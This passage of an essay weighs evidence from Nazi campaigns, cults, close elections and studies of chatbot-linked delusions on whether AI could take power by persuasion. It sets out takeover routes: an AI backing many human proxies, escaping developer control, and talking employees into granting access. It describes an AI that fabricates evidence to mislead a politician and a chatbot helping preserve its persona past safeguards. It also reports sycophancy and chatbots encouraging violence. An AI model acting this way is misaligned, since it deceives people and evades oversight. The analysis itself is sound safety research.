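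The study also measures only what a visit added to everything else the Nazis did, not the full effect of Hitler's leadership. A speech might have raised money, recruited members or given the whole party an energetic image, and a comparison of neighbouring regions would miss these effects. National press coverage could also have carried a speech to counties Hitler never visited. Selb and Munzert think such coverage mattered little, because the party's own newspaper had a low circulation and most other media were hostile. They conclude that economic despair and weak institutions explain more of the Nazis' success than Hitler's oratory.

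### Marches and local clubs

The Nazis rated mass rallies above other kinds of propaganda. In an internal memo from 1932, they preferred them to ten meetings, 1,000 posters and 10,000 pamphlets. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such displays worked by studying two Nazi marches through Hamburg in April 1932, which together had about 13,000 participants. Police files recorded the routes, and the city's address book showed where every household lived.

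The researchers compared changes in the vote at 622 polling stations. The Nazis gained about one percentage point more where every household lived within 200 metres of a march than where none did (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). Their average gain across the city was 5.6 points. The Nazi vote had not been growing faster along the routes before the marches. The extra point was still there in March 1933, nearly a year later, which is unusually long for an effect measured in campaign research.

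The marches increased support for the Nazis in areas where the party already had more than about 29% of the vote, but seem to have reduced it in areas below that level. The areas that moved towards the Nazis had more shopkeepers and white-collar workers, and the researchers suspect that disciplined columns of men impressed a middle class tired of disorder. Working-class areas were more likely to turn against the party. Like antisemitic radio under the Nazis, the marches worked best where people were already sympathetic.

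Support then spread to people who had not seen the marches. Caprettini and colleagues used death records from the 1918 flu epidemic to estimate which neighbourhoods had close ties, reasoning that places where deaths rose and fell together probably had more contact. Neighbourhoods with close ties to the marching routes also swung towards the Nazis. By November 1932, this indirect effect accounted for about half of the marches' influence.

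Selb and Munzert's results are easy to reconcile with those of Caprettini and colleagues, who contrast the two. A gain of one point can be detected by comparing streets within one city, but would be hard to detect by comparing whole counties. Even doubled to allow for the spread between neighbourhoods, the gain is small compared with a national rise of about 35 points in four years.

The party had far more persuaders among its ordinary members, who campaigned, paid dues and talked to their friends. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) examined how the party recruited them in 229 German towns and cities. The party grew faster where people belonged to more clubs, and it hardly mattered whether the clubs were for singing, hiking, chess or breeding animals. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined in towns with an above-average density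 of clubs, compared with 28 in the other towns. Clubs brought Nazi members into regular contact with people who had reason to trust them.

The clubs' history makes it less likely that towns with many of them were receptive to the Nazis for some other reason. Many clubs dated from the mid-nineteenth century, when the movement behind them was liberal and democratic, and the density of clubs in the 1860s also predicts where the Nazis later recruited well. Places with a democratic tradition seem unlikely to have had a hidden preference for Hitler. The link with clubs was weak in Prussia, which had a stable regional government, and strong in less stable states, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

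This evidence is less reassuring about AI than the evidence that speeches barely affected the vote. The members' conversations probably mattered more, so an AI that could hold those conversations for them might help a demagogue more than one that wrote better speeches. However, the members succeeded partly because people already knew them from the choir or the chess club.

### The crisis and the appointment

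Hitler's talent can't explain the timing of his success. He was already a practised speaker in 1928, and voters ignored his party. These are its results in national parliamentary elections:

| Election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |
| March 1933, with Hitler in office | 43.9% |

Between the first and third of these elections, the German economy collapsed. By 1932 nearly six million people were unemployed, about a quarter of the workforce. The unemployed rarely voted Nazi, but small business owners and salaried employees who feared ruin often did.

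Hardship alone did not produce Nazi voters, however. *From Finance to Fascism* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2020) studied the banking crisis of 1931, when two major German banks collapsed. Incomes fell sharply in the cities affected, but the Nazi vote surged only in places exposed to Danatbank, which had a Jewish manager. The surge was largest in cities with a long history of antisemitism. The most likely explanation is that the Nazis blamed Jews for the hardship, and Danatbank's failure seemed to confirm their story. Nazi propaganda may therefore have strongly influenced which party gained from the crisis, even though one more speech made little difference.

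The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. After July 1932 they and the Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could not form a majority without one of them. President Hindenburg's chancellors ruled through his decrees. Hindenburg disliked Hitler and refused to appoint him chancellor that summer. In November the Nazis lost votes, and by December many observers thought they would never come to power.

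Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 because a few conservatives, among them the former chancellor Franz von Papen, talked President Hindenburg into appointing him. They expected to control Hitler. Within months he had used the police to suppress his opponents and banned every other party.

In the end, Hitler needed the consent of very few people, but they had no reason to deal with him until he had a third of the voters and a private army. The regular army had found in a war game that Nazi storm troopers had a good chance of defeating it in a civil war, which encouraged its leaders to seek a compromise. The objection's third premise, that gaining power by social skill requires changing many minds, is partly right here. Millions of Germans did change their vote, but the crisis and the party's members probably influenced them more than Hitler's speeches did, and Nazi voters were still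 a minority.

### A winner and a loser

Some populists have won elections outright. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992 and became famous when he appeared briefly on television to tell his fellow rebels to surrender. In late 1997 he was far behind a former Miss Universe in polls for the 1998 presidential election. A year later he won with 56% of the vote. He then replaced the constitution and remained president until his death in 2013.

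A swing that large in a single year shows that voters can change their minds much faster than the American campaign experiments suggest. But Venezuelans had lost faith in the two parties that had dominated their politics for four decades, and incomes had been falling for most of the previous twenty years. American campaigns also persuade more people when voters can't rely on a party label. Nobody knows how many of Chávez's votes a duller speaker with the same programme would have won.

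William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for US president in 1896, is a better test of oratory because researchers have measured his effect. *Do Local Campaign Visits by a Populist Politician Matter in Elections?* describes him as an outstanding speaker who drew immense crowds. He toured the country by train while his opponent, William McKinley, stayed at home. In *Populist Persuasion in Electoral Campaigns*, Buggle and Vlachos compare counties on and off his route and estimate that a visit raised his share of the vote by about one percentage point on average. Bryan lost that election and two later ones.

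The estimates for Bryan and Hitler are similar, even though Bryan lost and Hitler became a dictator, so studying only Hitler could lead someone to give his speaking too much credit. Populist language may not win voters over either. *What is populism actually good for* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which respondents were 27 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate who agreed with them on policy, while populist rhetoric had no meaningful effect on their choice.

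### Influence that comes with the position

Leaders often seem most persuasive after they have won, when millions of supporters repeat their opinions. This influence may come from their position rather than from a talent that brought them to power, because people use their party's or leader's stance as a shortcut when deciding what to think. Political scientists call such signals cues.

In an American survey experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some people that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Both statements were true, because Trump had taken both sides of these issues at various times. Strong Republicans and people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, whether he took the liberal or the conservative side. The experiment gave people only his name and position, so an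 argument for the policy can't explain why they followed him.

Survey participants might follow a cue because they have nothing else to go on and nothing at stake. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) therefore studied real policy changes in Denmark. The Danish Liberal Party abandoned its earlier positions on unemployment benefits and early retirement, two prominent welfare issues. Slothuus and Bisgaard had surveyed the same people five times around these events. The party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their previous views. Because the surveys followed the same people, the change can't simply reflect unhappy supporters leaving and others replacing them.

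Parties usually explain why they have changed course, so some of the Danish effect may have come from arguments. Either way, an ordinary party with a loyal following, and without a leader like Hitler or Chávez, moved opinion further than skilled strangers usually do.

Another Danish study, *Party over Pocketbook* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021), tested cues on people with a personal stake in the policy. The cues moved their opinions at least as much as in earlier research, but did not lead them to go against their self-interest. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that persuading people to act against their own interests is unusually hard.

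Because people take cues from those they see as an authority or as on their side, a leader's hold over followers is poor evidence of how well that leader could persuade a neutral audience. For the same reason, an AI wouldn't need exceptional skill to influence people who already saw it that way. It would have to acquire that standing first, but it might do so by being useful, as popular assistants already are.

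### Was it talent or circumstance?

The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human abilities. His *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) argues that charisma is a skill like any other. Some people are better at it, probably because they learn more from each social encounter, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the same. Even if it only matched the best humans, it could combine the abilities of a charming politician, a scheming statesman and an inspiring company founder.

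Alexander also sees no reason for social skill to stop at the human maximum. If humans could reach a natural limit on running speed, many athletes would be bunched together at that limit. Instead, Usain Bolt stands out at the end of a bell curve, and where the curve ends depends on how many people have tried running. Alexander thinks charisma is distributed the same way, with Bill Clinton far ahead of others, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best human persuader were also the best possible one.

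This is a good argument against assuming a ceiling, but the comparison with running is weak. We can time Bolt with a stopwatch, but we mostly judge charisma by success, which also depends on luck. Even if charisma has no ceiling, there may be a limit to how many votes it can win. A speaker twice as charming as Clinton would still face people who had decided long ago or weren't listening. The contest with the elite debaters is better evidence for Alexander's argument than the careers of famous leaders, because AI clearly beat the debaters in text under the same rules.

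Sceptics reply that political genius may be mostly good timing. Famous leaders typically rose to power once or twice, in one country, and it is hard to name anyone who did it repeatedly in very different political systems. A chess champion, by contrast, beats almost everybody almost every time. Sceptics infer that chance affects politics so much that skill beyond a modest level adds little.

The lack of repeat winners is weaker evidence against the importance of skill than it looks. A political career takes decades and depends on citizenship and language, so hardly anyone gets a second attempt in another country, and those who win tend to stay where they are. An invented model shows that we would also expect few repeats even if skill mattered a lot. Suppose political success is the sum of skill and luck, both follow bell curves, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in success.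 The correlation between skill and success is then 0.5. A leader whose success is 5 standard deviations above average has an expected skill of 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 standard deviations above average. About one person in 160 is at least that skilled, which is half a million people in a country of 80 million. If this leader started again elsewhere with fresh luck, their expected success would be 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25 standard deviations above average. That is better than about nine people in ten, but far from enough to rule a country.

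The same model casts doubt on Alexander's claim that Clinton is 6 standard deviations above average in charisma. If luck matters this much, the most successful people are usually not the most skilled, and Alexander's list of impressive humans consists entirely of winners. The model also implies that someone who really was 6 standard deviations above average in skill would have an expected success 3 standard deviations above average, higher than all but about one in 740 people. Such skill would be an enormous advantage, but the person would still have only about a 1% chance of reaching the level of success that we set for the leader.

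Nobody knows how much of political success is due to skill. The Nazi vote rose about fourteenfold between 1928 and July 1932 while Hitler remained much the same speaker, so circumstances must explain most of the increase. But other politicians faced the same circumstances and failed. Alfred Hugenberg led Germany's main conservative nationalist party and owned a newspaper and film empire, which gave him a far better platform than Hitler had, yet his party fell from 14% of the vote in 1928 to 6% in July 1932. Something about the Nazis' message, organization or leadership let them use a crisis that Hugenberg could not, although we can't tell how much of it was Hitler's personal talent.

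### Backing many people and waiting

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to the claim that power is something like an efficient market, in which society notices anyone gaining too much and pushes back. The essay points out that Hitler and Lenin overcame this resistance, and argues that an AI could do the same through human proxies. A patient AI could help many ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and put more effort into those who make progress, so it might not need any particular attempt to succeed. A twentieth-century dictator had enough power to make a whole country build whatever infrastructure an AI might need.

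According to the essay, most people with such ambitions fail, and luck plays a part. But Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. It might not have to wait long, since AI itself could cause mass unemployment and political turmoil. The essay describes a takeover of this kind as unlikely, because a superintelligent AI would have faster routes to power, such as speeding up research into self-replicating nanotechnology. It uses dictators to show that persuasion at or slightly above the human level could be enough even without those routes.

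It argues that dictators were more than lucky, since openly planning to seize power is rare in general and much less rare among dictators. This suggests that planning helps, but it doesn't show how often planners succeed. Suppose one in ten million ordinary people becomes a dictator, and one in 10,000 of those who plan for it does. Planning then multiplies the chance by 1,000, but 9,999 out of 10,000 planners still fail. Biographies of dictators leave out the planners who failed, so we can't use them to check whether these numbers are realistic.

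Making many attempts can compensate for a low chance of success. If each proxy has an independent chance $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ proxies succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each proxy had the 1% chance from the model of skill and luck, 100 proxies would have a 63% chance of producing at least one ruler. This assumes that the AI can lend each proxy all of its skill and, much less plausibly, that their luck is independent. Proxies in the same country compete for the same office and depend on the same crisis. If the 100 proxies were spread over ten countries and those in each country shared the same luck, the AI would effectively have ten attempts, and its chance would fall to about 10%. The proxies would also share the risk of exposure, because investigators who caught one taking instructions from an AI would look for others.

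Waiting also has drawbacks for an AI. Lenin was the same person with the same aims throughout his years of failure, but AI companies replace their models frequently. An AI planning over decades would therefore have to pass its aims on to later models or keep a copy of itself running beyond its developers' control. Other AIs might help detect the scheme in the meantime.

Even a proxy who gained power might stop cooperating with the AI. According to the essay, AI surveillance should make this less of a problem for future dictators, because they could watch their subordinates more closely. But the AI would need to watch the dictator, who would control the police and might be able to switch it off. The German conservatives who made Hitler chancellor in 1933 also meant to use his talent with crowds for their own ends. They kept most of the other cabinet posts for themselves but lost control of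 the government within about six months.

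## How do cult leaders win devotion, and from how many?

Cult leaders have persuaded people to give up careers, families and occasionally their lives, whereas political leaders ask most of their supporters for little more than a vote. But cult leaders have rarely persuaded more than a few thousand people at a time to make such sacrifices.

### Who joined the Unification Church?

In the 1970s, many parents in Britain and the United States feared that the Unification Church had brainwashed their grown-up children. Its members, known as Moonies, believed the church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Well-educated young people left promising careers to sell flowers in the street for the church and agreed to marry people they had never met. Some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced their faith.

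For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied how people came to join the Unification Church. She interviewed a random sample of its British members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Of these, 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, as Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*. A review in The Spectator (1984) put the share who were still full-time members after two years at 4%.

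Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found a similar pattern in the United States. During a 21-day programme, 71% of potential recruits dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

Because people left so quickly, the church stayed small. Barker counted fewer than 150 members in Britain, where many people thought it had tens or even hundreds of thousands. A group's size settles at the number who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 100 people join each year and stay for a year and a half on average, membership levels off at 150. According to Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it in the 1970s.

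### Were they brainwashed?

By Barker's numbers, nine in ten guests resisted, and most converts recovered without a deprogrammer's help. That rules out brainwashing, if the word means a technique that people can neither resist nor recover from.

Believers in mind control have replied that it doesn't have to work on everyone. They find it remarkable that one in 25 people who went to a short workshop were working full-time for a new religion two years later. Some also argue that mind control explains why members stay, rather than why they join. The high turnover counts against this version too, but the church may still have had a strong hold on the few who stayed.

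The two sides also drew on different witnesses. Barker notes that supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed members condemned their old movements much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Psychological tests found little sign that converts were unusually weak or disturbed, though some clinical psychologists disputed the results.

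Almost nobody becomes a full-time Unificationist without meeting the church, so nearly all of that 4% must have joined because of contact with its members. No campaign experiment has led people to make so large a sacrifice. But the 4% is a share of people who had already agreed to spend days with the church. Of everyone who visited one of its centres at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still members two years later.

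### From guest to devotee

The best-known account of conversion, *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), is based on more than a year of observing the same church's first American followers. The paper uses a false name for the group. Moon led the movement from Korea, and a missionary the paper calls Miss Lee did the early recruiting, so his personal charm can't directly explain most of these conversions. She gained five committed converts in her first two years, and the group had more than 150 members by the end of 1964.

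Most of the selection happened before anyone met Miss Lee. The converts had long felt unhappy or frustrated, tended to look for religious answers to their problems, and were already dissatisfied with the established churches. They also met the group at a turning point, for example just after failing an exam, losing a business or moving to a new town.

Attention and affection came next. At the British workshops, members never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments. According to The Spectator, Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose. In the group Lofland and Stark studied, people typically grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even absurd. Lofland and Stark wrote that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One graduate student turned his life over to Miss Lee and weeks later had still not reconciled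 the doctrine with his intellect.

Other religious groups also recruit largely through friends. Everton's *Networks and Religion* recounts a 1980 finding by Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that people were much more likely to become Mormons if they first made Mormon friends. About one in 1,000 missionary calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of the meetings held in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Friendship doesn't explain the whole difference, because a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already.

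Close ties outside the group could stop a conversion. A newly married student left the group Lofland and Stark studied because his wife was unhappy there, although he still thought its message was probably true and took months to stop believing it. Most converts had nobody close enough to intervene. Galanter also found that people who joined had weaker ties to outsiders than people who dropped out late in the programme. Cults separate members from their families, but in these cases much of the separation happened before people joined.

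Commitment then grew in steps. Some people said they believed but did not act on it until they started living with or near committed members. It took 11 months to persuade one woman to give up her apartment and move into the group's shared house. Within two months she was completely dedicated, and she later went to Germany as a missionary. Members of the household gave their wages to the group and spent their free time looking for recruits.

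Finally, the doubters left. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the world to end soon. In that group, 14% of the leaders' close relatives left early, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. People with relatives inside had more to lose by leaving. As doubters leave, the remaining members become more uniform, so an outsider who meets only them will overestimate how well the group's methods work.

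Not every step in Lofland and Stark's model is essential. They built the model from the same converts they used to illustrate it, so all 15 with complete records would be expected to fit. *What Have We Learned from Process Models of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten later case studies, rejected several of the conditions, and found others only in some kinds of group. It singled out two conditions, friendship with members and intensive contact with them. According to *Sects & Stats* (Lewis, 2014), people do not always first meet a group through friends, and a movement's way of recruiting can change as it ages.

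A chatbot could supply some of this at almost no cost. A cult needs several members to keep one guest company all weekend, and shared houses to give converts the daily or even hourly contact that Lofland and Stark thought full commitment required. A chatbot is available to all its users at once, at any hour. However, it offers no community of believers, and a user who begins to doubt can leave easily, without giving up a home or a family.

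### Jonestown

Peoples Temple, the church led by the American minister Jim Jones, shows how far influence over a small group can go. In November 1978, people from Jonestown, its settlement in the Guyanese jungle, killed visiting US congressman Leo Ryan and four of his companions. A few hours later, Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most of them from cyanide.

The community had rehearsed the suicides several times, an extreme example of commitment that grows in steps. But it is unclear how many died willingly. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and the killing began with the babies. Gunfire stopped several people who tried to escape. Adults who might have refused were deep in the jungle, had just seen the children die and faced armed force. Persuasion had brought them there, but we can't separate its effect on that last day from those of coercion and despair.

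Jones's following was tiny compared with his fame. A month after the massacre, a Gallup poll found that 98% of Americans had heard or read about it, but the dead numbered about four for every million Americans. Barker also points out that Peoples Temple was unusual among new religions, partly because many of its members were poor. Most new religions never had more than a few thousand members, and many never reached a hundred.

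### What an average can hide

The studies of campaigns and advertising mostly report averages, and an average can be close to zero even if a message transforms a few people. Suppose a chatbot moves one user in 10,000 from 0 to 100 on a scale of devotion to it and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with 10,000 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.35 points, which is 35 times the average effect.

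It would be better to look for extreme cases directly, but that also takes a very large sample. If researchers followed 20,000 users and found nobody who had become devoted, they could rule out only rates above about one in 6,700, with 95% confidence. Among a billion users, that rate would mean about 150,000 devoted people. Experiments on AI persuasion haven't looked for devotion, and most involve a single short conversation.

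Here is what some invented rates would mean across a billion users:

| Share of users who become devoted | Number of people | Average effect on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Even the figure in the last row is about the number of people who died at Jonestown. But a thousand devoted users scattered across the world would be much less useful to an AI than a thousand followers in one settlement.

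Few of the devoted users may be able to help the AI. Suppose 10,000 of the billion users have jobs that matter to its plan. If one in 10,000 users is devoted, and devotion is equally common in every job, we should expect one person in those jobs to be devoted. The real number could be lower, because research on cults suggests that devotion is most likely among isolated people whose lives are in upheaval. It could also be higher, since people who work on AI probably talk to it more than most.

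The devoted users would not automatically work together, either. Members of a cult learn the same doctrine and correct each other, while a chatbot's users talk to it separately and may each come to believe a different story. A user's own messages may also have helped create the character they are devoted to, and that character may have aims that no other user's chatbot shares.

### Delusions involving chatbots

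Since 2025, newspapers and doctors have described people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots, often calling this "AI psychosis". In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. They labelled the messages with a language model, which agreed with human labellers about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

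More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In 21% of messages, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side had expressed romantic interest or friendship. The flattery and affection resemble the attention that Unification Church members gave their guests, but the messages can't show whether affection prolonged the conversations or already attached users invited it.

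These 19 people are not typical users, since many came from a support group and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The best evidence on how common such cases are comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Its researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot, or about one in 7,700 (Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026)). The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and rarely seemed to have set off new ones. Of the 28 people, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis.

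We can't apply this rate to a billion users. The patients were already receiving mental health care, so psychosis should be more common among them than among users in general. But some of them may never have used a chatbot, doctors may not have asked about it, and people who never sought treatment don't appear in the records. The study also covers only one medical centre and used a rating system that nobody has validated clinically.

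Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. This supports the point in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions. A delusion about a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it. However, the timing suggests that chatbots did contribute. Of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors were becoming more aware of the problem.

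Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe, while using a chatbot, that she could communicate with someone who had died. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania had a cause other than the chatbot, but whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. After reading the news, the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of such patients at his clinic, but it never came, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

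Emotional use of chatbots is far more common than psychosis. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are for purposes such as emotional support, advice or companionship. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, reported more than 40 million users in 2025. These figures include a lot of harmless use and don't measure how many people would make a sacrifice because a chatbot asked them to.

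### Harmed or directed?

To take over by persuasion, an AI would need to direct people, that is, get them to act for a purpose it has supplied. But nearly all the clinical evidence is about chatbots harming people, in the sense that talking to one makes their beliefs, health or behaviour worse.

Moore and colleagues' summaries of three of their cases make the difference clearer. One person believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, wanted to kill the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Another discussed drugs, mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. A third repeatedly took part in sexual role-play with a chatbot and came to treat its personality as something to preserve. The three had no common cause, and the first would have been a dangerous and unpredictable agent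 for anyone to use.

In many of these cases, the chatbot seems to have encouraged whatever the user brought to it. When users in the study disclosed violent thoughts, for example, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Such encouragement can be deadly, but it pushes each person further in a direction they were already going. A cult recruiter has the harder task of bringing people with different problems to the same doctrine and daily work. Sycophancy could help an AI win people's affection, but the AI would eventually have to stop agreeing with them and ask for something they did not already want.

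The third case comes closest to a chatbot directing its user. The user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into many conversations and kept improving it. Such help would be useful to an AI trying to survive its developers' changes. Here the user made the request, and there is no sign that the chatbot had a plan. An AI that did have one could ask thousands of attached users to do the same thing, and they would not need to know about one another.

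## Does gaining power require changing many minds?

The objection's third premise is that gaining power by social skill requires changing many minds. If it is false, small average effects on voters are much less reassuring. It might be false when a contest is close enough for a few votes to decide it, or when only a handful of people make the decision. A thousand devoted users would be a tiny share of a billion, but some plans for gaining power need far fewer than a thousand people.

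### Close elections

Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate would win by 50.5% to 49.5%, a lead of 100,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the opponent reduces that lead by two, so 50,001 switchers would change the winner. They make up half a percent of the electorate, or about one in every 101 of the leader's voters. Campaign contact shortly before American general elections gains about a quarter of that half a percent among the people it reaches, but the average effect in ballot measures is six times as large as needed.

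The persuader can't know in advance which elections will be this close. Suppose the polls show a tie, and the final margin varies around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. Persuading half a percent of voters to switch candidates adds one point to the margin, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. In 30 such races, the persuader should expect to change the winner in about two, which could decide who controls an evenly divided legislature.

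A takeover requires lasting control, but an election winner shares power with courts, officials and other politicians, and has to run again. With the 57% chance in each of five elections, a candidate would have a 6% chance of winning them all, compared with 3% without the AI's help. The losing side would also respond by copying the winner's methods, choosing better candidates or investigating how it lost. Secrecy would make a response less likely, but covert persuasion by chatbots has had very little effect so far. Open persuasion works better, but Velez and colleagues point out that it is easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a consumer backlash.

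One victory can be enough if the winner uses it to end fair elections, as Hitler did after becoming chancellor. But an AI that helped someone win narrowly would need that person to want permanent power and to keep following its advice. Backing many candidates would give it more chances to find such a person.

### How many people have to agree?

Inside a company or government, the number of people an AI must persuade depends on the rules. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of talking any given employee into giving it access it shouldn't have, and each employee decides independently. If any one of 20 employees could grant the access alone, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If three particular employees all had to approve, the same 10% chance with each would give the AI a 0.1³ chance of getting access, or one in 1,000.

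The 88% figure also holds only if employees who refuse keep quiet. Suppose instead that 10% of those approached help, 30% report the attempt, and 60% do nothing. If the AI approaches them one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, its chance of getting help before being reported is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Rules on approval and reporting can therefore protect an organization even if its staff are no harder to persuade than anyone else.

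The third premise is false as a general claim, because some valuable decisions need only one person's consent. Whether an AI could get that consent is a separate question, and studies of voters provide little evidence about it. We can't use them to determine whether the 10% in this example should be 1% or 50%.

### The adviser who is usually right

Officials might believe an AI because it has served them well, regardless of how well it argues. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, describes hypothetical AIs that outperform humans at every remote job and make AI research 100 times faster. In this scenario, the AIs are trying to make officials believe particular falsehoods, either because someone tampered with their training or because they seek power themselves.

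In the post's main example, an AI tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician has reason to listen, because they once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and their state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over the next month, other sources seem to confirm the accusation. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report includes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were misguided, and constituents email about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks it for evidence on the adviser's side, it offers the weakest it can find.

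Checking several sources protects the politician only if the sources are independent. If six sources each repeat a false claim one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all six will repeat it once in a million times. If all six get their information from the same AI, they will all repeat it one time in ten, and their agreement will look the same to the politician.

The post predicts that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a trusted colleague, often just by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. It does not predict that the AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Officials could protect themselves by checking more of what the AI tells them, but they would then work more slowly than rivals who trusted it. The post also argues that governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, for example, US Defense Secretary Pete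 Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

Sceptics reply that politicians already rely on technical experts, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. These experts have some influence but aren't extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived politicians who trusted them too much or too little. On this view, AI advisers will cause similar problems unless events become so complicated that leaders can't understand them even when advisers with opposing views explain them.

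Those who find the scenario plausible answer that an AI would have a much larger role than a human expert. It could be a politician's assistant as well as their adviser, summarizing the documents they read and the conversations they missed. It could also advise many other officials at once. A human adviser with an agenda has trouble influencing so many decision-makers, and the politician still does most of the thinking about whether to believe that adviser.

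This answer makes the scenario more plausible, but it also supports another of the sceptics' points, that the scenario is really about deferring to competence. The politician believes the AI because it is usually right, and would believe it even if it wrote dull memos. We therefore can't use evidence about the limits of persuasion to rule the scenario out, or evidence that AI wins debates to show that it is likely.

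### How much do people trust AI advice?

At least one national leader has already been impressed by a chatbot's advice. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time report that President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. People celebrated in the streets after American forces seized Maduro the following month, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

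We don't know whether the answer affected Trump's decision. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats and had evidently thought about capturing Maduro before he asked. The story better shows how easily an adviser can gain credit, since one correct prediction seems to have been enough. Democratic lawmakers later questioned his reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot for foreign policy and warned that its answers could be wrong or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

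Experiments can separate the effect of an adviser's record from the effect of its arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with an adviser. In one experiment with 420 students, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, it always argued for a wrong answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many of those who had conversations with the AI accepted its wrong answer to the fifth question.

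| AI's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

After being right four times, the AI talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of, which is a small-scale version of the trusted-adviser scenario. In the other column, the AI's record made no reliable difference, because the students had no good way to learn what it was. Officials often have no good way to learn an adviser's record either, because a policy's results may take years to appear, and even then it is hard to tell how much the advice contributed.

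Jones and colleagues also found that people tend to trust the AI from the start and trust it less only when they learn that it was wrong. An AI adviser may therefore not need years of good service before people believe it. In an earlier experiment, participants who saw the AI get every question wrong noticed that it was unreliable, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. An official who caught an AI in a lie might dismiss the lie as a mistake.

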